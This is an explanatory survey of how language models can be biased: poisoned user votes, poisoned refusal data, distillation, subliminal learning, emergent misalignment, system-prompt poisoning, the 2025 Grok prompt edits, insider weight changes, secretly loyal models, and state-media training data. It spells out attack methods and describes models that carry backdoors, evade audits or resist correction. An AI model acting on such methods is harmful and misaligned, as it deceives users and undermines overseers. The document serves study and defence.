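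Editing pairs of replies requires access to the dataset, but Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, examined what one ordinary user could do with only prompts and votes. The user can't write the replies that enter the training data, because the model writes them. The attack depends on the model's ability to give different answers to the same prompt.

The user first asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. In one experiment, the false statement described an invented animal called a wag, and the true one was that no such species exists. The user upvotes the false statement when the model produces it and downvotes the true one. The developer later trains the model on these votes along with everyone else's, which makes it more likely to produce the false statement. Some of this change carries over when other users just ask what a wag is.

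The main experiments used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that works with single votes. For each reply, KTO compares the model being trained with the original:

**r = log [ P(reply | prompt, new model) ÷ P(reply | prompt, original model) ]**

Training raises r for replies that users liked and lowers it for replies they disliked. The random choice keeps both statements possible. If the model never gave the false statement, the user could not vote for it, and if the model always gave that statement, training could hardly make it more likely.

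Hillel and colleagues tried the first step on GPT-5, which gave the false statement 43% of the time. They did not train GPT-5 on any votes, but they ran the whole attack on open models with 7 billion parameters. Their standard training set had 2,000 ratings, 200 of them poisoned.

| Planted content | Model picks from two prepared answers | Model writes its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5% before, 51% to 65% after | Returned to its original answer |
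| False financial news | 34% before, 80.7% after | Returned to its original answer |
| Insecure computer code | 53% after | 60% after |

The 65% rate for the invented animal came from prompts that ended with the plain question about wags. Hillel and colleagues give no starting rate for the insecure code.

People seldom ask an assistant to pick from two prepared answers, so the results for free writing are more relevant to ordinary use. The model did not adopt the false facts in free writing even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, false content appeared in 16% of answers.

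Insecure code was easier to plant, perhaps because the model could already write it. Hillel and colleagues suggest that teaching a model to prefer one familiar behaviour over another is easier than making it contradict what it has learned. If so, a preference between two well-known printer brands might be easier to plant than a belief in wags, but they did not test a brand preference.

The effect was also much smaller with DPO, which trains on pairs of replies. Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable to KTO's, but report 11% for prepared answers and 5% for free writing.

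The attack's success in practice would depend on how developers use feedback. Hillel and colleagues assume that the developer trains directly on user votes, keeps the strange prompts attached to them, and lets one person supply a tenth of the ratings. They also constructed the voting records instead of collecting them from a live service. But they note that companies do update models using feedback from ordinary users, and cite OpenAI's account of an update that made GPT-4o too flattering.

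A tenth of the votes would be 100,000 on a service that trains on a million. But the number of poisoned votes may matter more than their share. With 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. This result is for prepared answers and doesn't show that 100 votes would be enough among millions.

### Bias by refusal

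A model can also be biased in what it refuses to discuss. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) exploited the training that teaches assistants to refuse dangerous requests. They added examples in which the assistant refused harmless questions about a chosen group, such as men, lawyers or the Democratic Party. They also added examples in which it answered the same questions about comparable groups normally, so that the model would learn to refuse because of the group rather than the question.

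With 1,200 poisoned examples out of 10,000, four open models refused an average of 87.75% to 90.5% of questions about the chosen groups, but only about 2% of questions on other subjects. With 200 poisoned examples, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model still refused 68%. Al Mamun and colleagues measure bias as the gap in how often the model answers helpfully. If it refuses 68% of questions about one group and 2% about others, the gap is 98% − 32% = 66 percentage points.

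Such refusals can affect people who never use the model. In one test, a hiring system used a poisoned model to summarise CVs before selecting candidates. The model refused to summarise CVs from graduates of a chosen university, which produced a 27-point gap in selection. An applicant rejected this way would see no sign of the refusal. In a medical assistant called ChatDoctor, a poison rate of 1% produced a 23-point gap against patients of a chosen ethnicity.

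Assistants already refuse some requests, so the poison only has to extend refusal to a new subject. Al Mamun and colleagues argue that this takes smaller changes to the weights than teaching a new behaviour. In their main experiments, they trained for 100 passes through the data, compared with five to ten in the other instruction-tuning experiments above, so a developer who trained for fewer passes might see a weaker effect. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker trains a LoRA adapter and uploads it to a sharing site. The adapter can affect only products whose developers install it.

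This bias affects one group but can appear in answers to many kinds of question, from medicine to hiring. A test that scores only the claims in the answers would miss a biased refusal, because a refusal contains no slanted claim.

### From teacher to student

Distillation can carry a bias from a teacher model to the student that trains on its answers, and from there into products the attacker had nothing to do with. Chaudhari and colleagues found that the bias could become stronger in the student. After they poisoned the teacher with 25 product-review summaries, adverts for Gibble appeared in 69.4% of the teacher's answers on that task and 76.9% of the student's. The difference is small compared with the variation between their three runs, but the student was also more biased than the teacher in every other pair of models they tested.

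The change was much larger when the attacker wanted the adverts to spread. For this attack, Chaudhari and colleagues drew 50 poisoned examples, 0.5% of the teacher's training set, from a variety of tasks. They then tested both models on tasks that neither had seen in this training. The table below gives the share of answers that contained the planted content, an advert in the first four rows and a phishing link in the last.

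| Teacher | Student | Teacher's biased share | Student's biased share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | Gemma2-2B | 5.6% | 33.4% | 6.0 |
| Qwen2-14B | Qwen2-7B | 1.6% | 38.0% | 23.8 |
| Qwen2-14B | Gemma2-2B | 1.6% | 46.8% | 29.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | Qwen2-7B | 4.4% | 44.8% | 10.2 |
| Gemma2-9B (phishing link) | Qwen2-7B | 5.6% | 32.0% | 5.7 |

The ratios are large partly because the teachers' rates are so low. In a test of 500 answers, 1.6% is only eight. The students' own rates are a better measure of the harm. A third to nearly half of their answers on new tasks contained the planted content.

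This probably happened because the student's training data contained far more poison than the teacher's. In the first pair, the student trained on 5,000 of the teacher's answers, spread over ten tasks. The teacher put adverts in 69.2% of its answers on those tasks, so about 3,460 of the student's training examples contained one. The poison rate in the teacher's own training data was only 0.5%. The adverts also appeared in so many kinds of task that the student could easily learn to add them everywhere.

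The attacker needs some idea of which questions the student's developer will ask, because Chaudhari and colleagues drew the 50 poisoned questions from the same pool as the student's. A brand name in most of the training answers would be obvious to anyone who read a few of them. A slant without a fixed name or link would be harder to spot. One such slant, towards poems set in the United States, also grew in distillation, from 76.0% in the teacher to 89.0% in the student.

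### Preferences carried by unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs can acquire the teacher's preference even when those outputs never mention it, an effect known as subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model to love cats, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They removed outputs containing anything except numbers and separators, and trained another copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. This student was never told to love cats, but it often named the cat as its favourite animal.

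*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) compares such a student with a clean baseline, using a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The model chose cats in 3.1% of answers before fine-tuning, 2.9% after fine-tuning on numbers from an unbiased teacher, and 91.1% after fine-tuning on numbers from the biased teacher. Since the unbiased teacher's numbers did not produce the preference, the biased teacher's numbers must have carried it.

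Nief and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to explain the effect. Zur and others suggested that some of a model's outputs are entangled, so a weight change that makes certain numbers more likely also makes the word "cat" more likely. Schrodi and others traced the effect to the tokens on which teacher and student would have differed, and found that it disappeared when training skipped those tokens.

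Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model chose wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. An effect that depends on the system prompt would reach fewer users, because operators write their own prompts.

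However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effect doesn't need LoRA, and that teacher and student can differ in starting weights, training data, size and architecture. These experiments used pretrained models that had not yet been trained as assistants, which may explain some of the disagreement. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer through numbers between OLMo and Qwen assistants. With an OLMo teacher that preferred cats, the Qwen student chose cats in 1.2% of answers, down from 2.0% before training.

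Ordinary text seems to carry biases between model families more easily than numbers do. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes earlier work by Draganov and colleagues in which a dataset of concise answers passed biases from one family to another. It also finds that different teachers appear to express the same bias through different words, so there may be no single set of words to search for. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) turns the method into an attack, in which a teacher with a racist or sexist system prompt writes harmless-looking training text that passes the bias to an aligned model.

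These experiments show that a bias can reach a subject absent from the training data, but most don't show that it spreads across many subjects. When a student model learns a preference for cats from numbers, the tests mostly measure that one preference. Nief and colleagues also trained their students entirely on the biased teacher's outputs. An attacker who supplied 1% of a developer's data would have much less influence. Some preferences don't transfer at all. In their tests with Qwen, a preference for dolphins had no effect at any LoRA rank.

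### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is the strongest evidence that fine-tuning on one subject can change answers on many others. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment by Betley and colleagues. When they presented nearly identical flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the difference must have come from the intention the examples implied. On one account, the model treats bad examples as evidence about the kind of author it should imitate, which affects its answers on every subject.

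The same paper tests a version of this idea by examining a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. It finds a pattern in them that exists before fine-tuning and is linked to a harmful persona. Suppressing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had never had the bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

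The paper also finds that spreading a fixed quantity of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment. Similarly, in the advertising experiments, the Gibble adverts spread only when the poisoned examples came from many tasks. The variety of the poisoned data may therefore matter more than its quantity to how widely the effects spread, although the two sets of experiments measure very different behaviour.

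Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that this broad misalignment varied from question to question, and that the model's activations before fine-tuning could help predict where it would appear. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether the spread of misalignment should count as emergent, and examines whether similarities in the original model can explain it.

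An attacker who wants to promote a company or party would gain little from emergent misalignment in this form. It makes a model worse in general, which users are likely to notice, and doesn't favour any particular side. A chosen slant might spread the same way, for example if a model learned to imitate a partisan author, but the experiments on flawed code don't test that. The closest evidence is still the broad political lean found in the 2024 study by Chen and others.

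## Bias set by whoever controls the instructions or the weights

Poisoned training data has to survive collection, filtering and further training before it affects users. Someone who can edit the system prompt avoids all of these steps. Because the prompt comes before every conversation, adding one sentence can change answers on unrelated topics from the next conversation onwards. Deleting that sentence ends the effect on new conversations.

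A prompt can affect so many subjects because assistants can follow general instructions. The Gibble adverts spread to new tasks only after the model was trained on varied poisoned examples. An instruction to mention Gibble wherever possible needs no such examples, because the model can already work a company name into a recipe or a summary.

The clean baseline is also unusually good, because the weights stay the same. Anyone who has both versions of the prompt can ask the same model the same questions with each and compare the answers, but users normally have neither version.

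### Experiments with altered prompts

Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, define this attack by comparing a model's answers under two prompts. If s is the original system prompt, p is the poisoned one and f gives the model's answer, the attack works on a set of questions X when

**f(p, x) ≠ f(s, x) for every question x in X**

The set needs only one question, and a larger set means a broader attack. However, the definition does not specify the direction of the change, and a model that words its answers differently on each attempt could meet the definition without any attack.

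Guo and Cai tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were judging the emotion in a sentence, recognising spam, finding security flaws in code, comparing decimal numbers and answering logic questions. They assumed the attacker could edit the prompt but not alter the model or control what later users asked.

Direct instructions worked best. In one example, a model scores sentences from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the attacker adds an instruction to lower every score by 0.3. A model that follows it is biased by about −0.3 on every sentence that originally scored at least 0.3. Guo and Cai rated direct instructions highly effective for every model and task. For instance, models missed flaws they had previously found in a piece of code when the prompt included a claim that the code had no vulnerabilities.

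False examples in the prompt had a narrower effect. They mostly changed answers to questions that resembled the examples, although the effect was stronger when the model's context also included earlier parts of the conversation.

The attack that would be hardest to spot used examples with correct answers but faulty reasoning. In one example, 9.8 was greater than 9.7 because 8 is greater than 7. The answer is right, but the same reasoning would make 7.18 greater than 7.8, because 18 is greater than 8. Someone who checked only the answers in the prompt would find no mistake. The attack worked well on GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, moderately on the larger reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering), and poorly on the smaller DeepSeek-R1. Asking the model to reason step by step did not protect users, and in the number task they had to supply the correct steps themselves.

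These experiments are proofs of concept. Guo and Cai graded each combination as highly, partly or not effective instead of reporting success rates, and developers have since released much stronger models. Most of the tasks have right answers, so the results are better evidence that a prompt can make an answer wrong than that it can slant advice without anyone noticing.

Guo and Cai describe how attackers who don't work for the operator could exploit a flaw in its software, compromise a code library it relies on, or intercept its traffic with the model. An attacker could also publish an app that already contains a slanted prompt and wait for people to install it. Guo and Cai did not test any of these methods, and the best-known real case seems to have involved an insider.

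### Grok in May 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It replies publicly when users of Musk's social network X tag it under a post. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide", an unfounded claim about the killing of white people in South Africa, in replies to posts on other subjects.

When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then wrote at length about attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) describes a similar reply to a video of a kitten playing with drops of water from a tap. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) reports that threads about Pope Leo and Donald Trump's trip to Qatar were also affected.

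Not every reply endorsed the claim. Under the kitten video, Grok called the claim highly contentious and said it lacked credible evidence. The edit changed the subject of Grok's replies more consistently than the side they took, so a test that counted only endorsements would have missed much of the effect. SiliconANGLE noted that Grok raised the subject under only some posts. These are examples rather than a count, so how widely the bias spread is unknown, but it clearly affected replies to posts well outside South African politics.

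Users noticed quickly because the replies were public and plainly off topic. Some asked Grok to explain the replies, and its explanations conflicted. It told users that its creators at xAI had instructed it to accept the claim (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*). It told Mediaite that a fine-tuning update had given the topic too much weight. A model receives its system prompt as text and can sometimes repeat it, but it has no such record of its training. The explanation about instructions is therefore more plausible than the one about fine-tuning, though neither is good evidence by itself.

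xAI published its account on Thursday. It said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday, had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The change had broken the company's policies and bypassed its review process for prompts, according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok’s unprompted white genocide mentions* reported that xAI blamed an employee but did not identify that person.

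The episode lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media, and Grok appeared to work normally the next day. SpaceDaily reported that xAI promised to make Grok's system prompts public, change its review process and set up a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock. xAI also said extra checks would stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

By Thursday, many of the replies had been removed, which makes it harder to work out how many posts the edit affected. xAI did not disclose exactly how the chatbot had been changed, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Outsiders therefore have to rely on xAI's claim that the edit was unauthorised.

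xAI had also blamed an unauthorised edit for an incident in February, three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Grok later questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder reported that xAI had not said whether the May edit was responsible.

### Unauthorised edits and owners' choices

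A model's owner can also slant its answers. In July 2025, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed an instruction, apparently its own, from Grok's prompt, as NPR reported in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts, and that the changes to Grok's prompt seemed to have encouraged toxic replies. An owner may therefore choose an instruction without foreseeing or wanting all of its effects on the answers.

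A bias towards the owner can also arise without any such instruction. In the same month, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it.

All three kinds of change can give users the same slanted answer. The May edit was an attack if xAI's account is correct, because someone changed the chatbot without permission. A slant that the owner chooses and documents is an ordinary bias, which customers and journalists can criticise and competitors can avoid. A slant that the owner, or a few of its senior staff, chooses but conceals is hard to classify, because it has all the approval it needs inside the company but users have no more warning than they had in May.

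These cases all involve Grok, but that doesn't show that xAI has more of them than other developers do. Grok's replies on X are public, so thousands of people can see a strange answer and compare it with others. A private assistant shows each answer to one user, who may take a slight preference for one brand as honest advice.

### Changes to the weights

An insider who wants a bias to persist after someone corrects the prompt can change the weights. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, compare this with poisoning the public web, where an outsider cannot tell which pages will survive filtering or how they will affect the model. An employee with access to post-training data can study the filters first and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably check this data less rigorously than web text, because companies expect attacks to come from outside.

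Executives can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. Junior engineers lack that authority, but they handle the data and weights every day and attract less attention. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, and a state could recruit someone in either position.

They do not expect much interest from criminals, who could earn more from stolen weights or ransomware. That argument is weaker for a company that wants an assistant to recommend its products, since it would profit from the extra sales.

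Developers can easily catch an attacker who adds random noise to a model's weights or sets many of them to zero, because the model's prediction errors jump above those recorded during training. Such changes damage a model more than they bias it. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a model swap, in which an attacker trains a biased version separately and puts it in place of the approved one. The developer can detect a swap with a checksum, a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does. But a checksum can only confirm that the model in use is the one the company approved, so it can't reveal bias that an insider added before approval.

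An attacker doesn't need an insider's help to alter an open model, because its developer publishes the weights. Anyone can download the model, train a slant into it and offer the result as an improved or more convenient version. Only people who use the altered copy get the bias.

One weakness of attacking through an altered copy is that the original model remains available for comparison. A cautious developer can compare the two models' answers, or download the weights only from their original source and verify the checksums. Checksums are less useful for the many legitimate copies that volunteers compress to run on smaller computers, because compression also changes the files. Further training on clean data may weaken the slant without removing it, as happened with the slanted summarisers.

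The routes differ in who can use them and in how long the bias lasts.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | When it takes effect | What ends it | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited system prompt | Permission to edit the prompt, or a way into the operator's software | The next conversation | Restoring the old prompt | A record of edits, or odd answers |
| Insider change to training | Training data or the systems that process it | The release of the newly trained model | Returning to an earlier version or retraining; later training may weaken it | Data records, or tests of the model |
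| Swapped weights | The files the company runs | When the company loads the new file | Restoring the approved file | A checksum |
| Altered copy of an open model | Only the public weights and somewhere to share them | When someone installs the copy | Each developer replacing its own copy | Comparison with the original |

Editing the prompt biases answers fastest and most broadly, but it leaves a readable sentence that one person can delete. Changing the training takes longer and has less predictable results, but nobody can find the bias just by reading the weights. Distributing an altered copy of the model requires the least access, but the copy usually reaches the fewest users unless a popular product adopts it.

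Banerjee and Aarne consider broad political bias the least worrying way to subvert a model, because evaluators can find it by asking many politically sensitive questions. Their argument is convincing for a strong slant on a subject that evaluators think to test, but less so for a two-point preference in product advice. They acknowledge that removing a bias is harder than finding it, because developers can rarely trace it to particular examples among trillions of tokens.

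### Secret loyalties

Most attacks on a model favour a fixed claim, product or party. A model with a secret loyalty instead serves a particular person or group, and the most general form would work out for itself what helps them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar drew attention to the idea in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), arguing that models secretly loyal to an institution's leaders could help a small group seize power.

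In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Their summary for a general audience adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally. Grok 4's searches for Musk's views could fit the first definition, but would not fit the second if xAI's explanation is right.

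Secret loyalties differ in how often they affect the model and how much they leave to its judgement. At one extreme, a password makes the model produce a fixed output, which is an ordinary backdoor. At the other, the model looks for chances to help the principal in every conversation and chooses its own methods. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) gives the intermediate example of a model that behaves normally on 99% of questions but nudges users towards North Korea's point of view whenever they discuss the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions.

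This would be a global bias with a breadth of about 1%. If the tilt were 0.20 on each affected question, the average over all questions would be

**0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002**

or a fifth of a percentage point. A general test would almost certainly miss it, but a test about Korea could find it easily.

Experiments are part of the reason to take such loyalties seriously. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained open models of three sizes to favour one politician under narrow conditions, and testers who could only question the models rarely detected the bias. Audits that might do better are discussed with the methods for telling an attack from ordinary bias. Kwon and colleagues also point out that an insider might compromise the systems meant to catch a disloyal model. They cite Bowers and others, who found that 32 poisoned examples were enough to put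 a backdoor in a safety classifier, a program that screens a model's inputs or outputs.

Banerjee worries most about access by company leaders and by states with agents inside the companies. He also expects AI systems to take over much of the work of developing new ones. A model loyal to an attacker could then pass that loyalty to its successors without the attacker's further help. The attack would no longer end when the company replaced the poisoned weights, as it usually would.

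One reason to doubt that an attacker could manage this is that training might produce the wrong loyalty. A model trained to serve one dictator could learn to support authoritarian governments in general, which would be much easier to notice. Experiments on emergent misalignment show that the effects of narrow training can spread in this way. Banerjee thinks this is unlikely to stop an attacker, because the loyalties in Lamerton and Roger's work and one other study stayed within their intended limits. But those loyalties were fairly narrow, and Kwon and colleagues treat it as an open question whether current methods can produce a broader one.

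Researchers also disagree about how hard a general loyalty would be to create. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that it is probably harder than a backdoor, because the model has to learn what would help the principal in many different situations. One respondent objects that a model has already learned who a government or politician is and roughly what they want, so a short instruction might be enough. The objection is strongest for a system prompt, which can draw on that knowledge directly. But a system prompt is in plain text and works only until someone deletes it, so an attacker who wants a lasting loyalty still has to train it into the weights.

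Later training could remove a loyalty that an insider adds to a model. If the insider adds it nine months into a year-long training run, it has to survive three more months of legitimate training. The insider could avoid this by adding it at the end, but developers keep updating their models after release. Banerjee concludes that the attacker would also have to make the model resist correction, which is harder than adding the loyalty.

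Defenders have some advantages too. Each loyalty has a principal, and Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, or 500 to 2,000 counting every insider with enough access. Evaluators could test for favouritism towards each of them. A single attacker is also unlikely to compromise every major developer, so evaluators could use models from different companies to check one another's answers. Banerjee doubts that this check will last, because he thinks one company's models will probably become too advanced for any rival model to judge.

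## State media and propaganda sites as sources of bias

A government that controls its country's press can influence a language model without access to the company that builds it. Developers train models on large amounts of news and on copies of that news elsewhere on the web, so a slant shared by a country's newspapers can end up in a model's weights. The strongest evidence that this has already happened to commercial models comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026).

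Waight and colleagues ran six studies, five on China and one comparing 37 countries. In two they looked for state-written text in training data, in one they tested what such text does to a model, and in three they compared commercial models' answers in different languages. They accept that each result has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six.

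### Chinese state text in training data

The researchers began with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to scripts from the central government. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for the same wording in the about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training set made from Common Crawl. Two documents matched if they shared enough five-word sequences to suggest copying. When two research assistants checked a sample of the weakest matches, one saw copying in 86% of them and the other in 95%.

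About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24.0%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

The paper reports that the 1.64% amounts to 41 times as many documents as Chinese-language Wikipedia supplied. But the count of state text includes copies on any site, while the Wikipedia count includes only pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers also searched for copied Wikipedia text, the ratio fell to 12, which is still large. Only 12% of the documents matching state text came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked all those sites would still keep most of the state's wording.

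Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the team tested what their models had memorised. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state text and gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the general Chinese web. A model is unlikely to produce the same ten words by chance, so these models had probably been trained on the text, though the test doesn't show whether that training changed their answers.

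The researchers gave extra training to Llama 2 13B, an open model originally trained on very little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. They gave every version the same instruction tuning in English and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o then judged whether that version or the original model had given the answer more favourable to the Chinese government.

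If the extra text had no effect, the altered model would win about half of these comparisons. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it won almost 80%. Unscripted state news and ordinary web text also made the model's answers more favourable to the government, though less strongly, so some of the effect comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democratic country, but after training on 64,000 ordinary web documents instead, it still answered that China is an autocracy.

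This is the only one of the six studies that shows state text causing a slant, because the researchers chose the text they trained the model on. It is weaker evidence about commercial models, where articles like these are scattered among trillions of other tokens. The researchers also added the state text near the end of training, when text tends to have more influence, and trained a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights. Waight and colleagues therefore present the experiment as support for a plausible mechanism, not as an estimate of how far any commercial model has shifted.

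The slant also carried over into other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and weaker in Korean, which shares fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese training text. English answers changed too, but less than Chinese ones.

### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state text, their answers should be more favourable to China's government when a user writes in Chinese. The team put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each question had been asked in. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time on 70 questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on 191 questions about other subjects.

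The researchers extended the test to other models and countries, using a language model as the judge. The Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer about China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The percentage was higher for the larger model from each company. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

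Questions written by researchers may not resemble what people ask, so the team repeated the test with 952 real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Most came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and the rest from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model again favoured China more in Chinese. About half of the Chinese-language political requests in a WildChat sample asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a work document. A slant in those answers could reach people who never used the chatbot.

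The researchers asked the same questions in different languages, so the audits show that language changes the answer, but not why. People who write in Chinese may be more positive about China than people who write in English for reasons unrelated to the state, and a developer's post-training may work differently in each language.

English answers are an imperfect substitute for a clean baseline. In the Llama experiment, state text shifted English answers too, so comparing languages misses any slant that appears in both. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the prompts when the two were compared in the same language, in English as well as Chinese. Measuring only the difference between DeepSeek-R1's Chinese and English answers could make it look fairly neutral.

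### Press freedom in 37 countries

The final study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. The researchers chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Poland and Vietnam, so that one government's media policy would affect most of the text in that language. They asked four GPT and Claude models 4,941 questions about these countries, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

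The less free a country's press, the more asking in its own language shifted models' answers in its government's favour. For the countries with the freest media, asking in the national language made little difference or produced slightly more critical answers. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press also differ from freer ones in wealth, in how much text they put online and in many other ways. But the pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, which rules out the explanation that some languages make models more positive about every government.

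The company audits date from November 2023 to February 2025, and the companies have since retired most of the models, so Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, led a repeat of the main studies on current models. Across 38 countries, he reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how far answers in the national language favour the government, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Every current model he tested still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and newer models tended to slant more in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine models in both languages.

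The newer models also completed far more of the state phrases. Larger models generally memorise more text of every kind, so this doesn't necessarily mean their training data contains more state media.

Refusals may follow a similar pattern. AP's *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026) describes a study by Meta's Oversight Board in which Claude agreed to make a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to make one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. The difference could come from training data or from a developer's caution about countries that punish such criticism.

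The slant that Waight and colleagues found needs no trigger, so in the terms used for planted bias it is global among people who write in the affected language. As far as anyone has tested, it is limited to political subjects. They expect any large institution to have this kind of influence if it publishes a great deal, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language with little other text. In their Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they write that they have no evidence that governments were trying to influence models in the past. Whether or not unintended influence counts as an attack, anyone who wants to bias a model deliberately now has a working example.

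### Sites built for machines to read

A network of websites called Pravda, which has no connection with the newspaper of that name, appears to be trying to bias language models' answers. Its sites republish Russian state media and posts by pro-Kremlin commentators. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) counts about 150 sites, of which about 40 are in Russian and have web addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

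The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, suggested that the network's real audience was software, and named the tactic "LLM grooming". Its article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, calls this only a "potential intent". *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), says the network is "almost certainly" meant to influence language models. Both sources infer this from the network's behaviour, and neither cites a document or witness that confirms the aim.

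The sites' design suits crawlers. DFRLab found that Pravda's English-language site publishes a sitemap, a directory of its pages that lets a crawler find all of them quickly. Common Crawl had archived 37 of the site's articles by November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. But a single monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, they would make up about 0.002% of it.

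DFRLab expects this material to skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It cites the 250-document result, which concerned rare triggers, but the war in Ukraine is one of the most heavily covered subjects on the web. The risk is greater for claims that only the network and its sources discuss.

Nobody has yet shown that a model memorised Pravda articles. DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta without chat training, had memorised older propaganda by giving it the first sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue. DFRLab didn't use Pravda articles because Pravda published most of them after the model's training data ends in December 2023.

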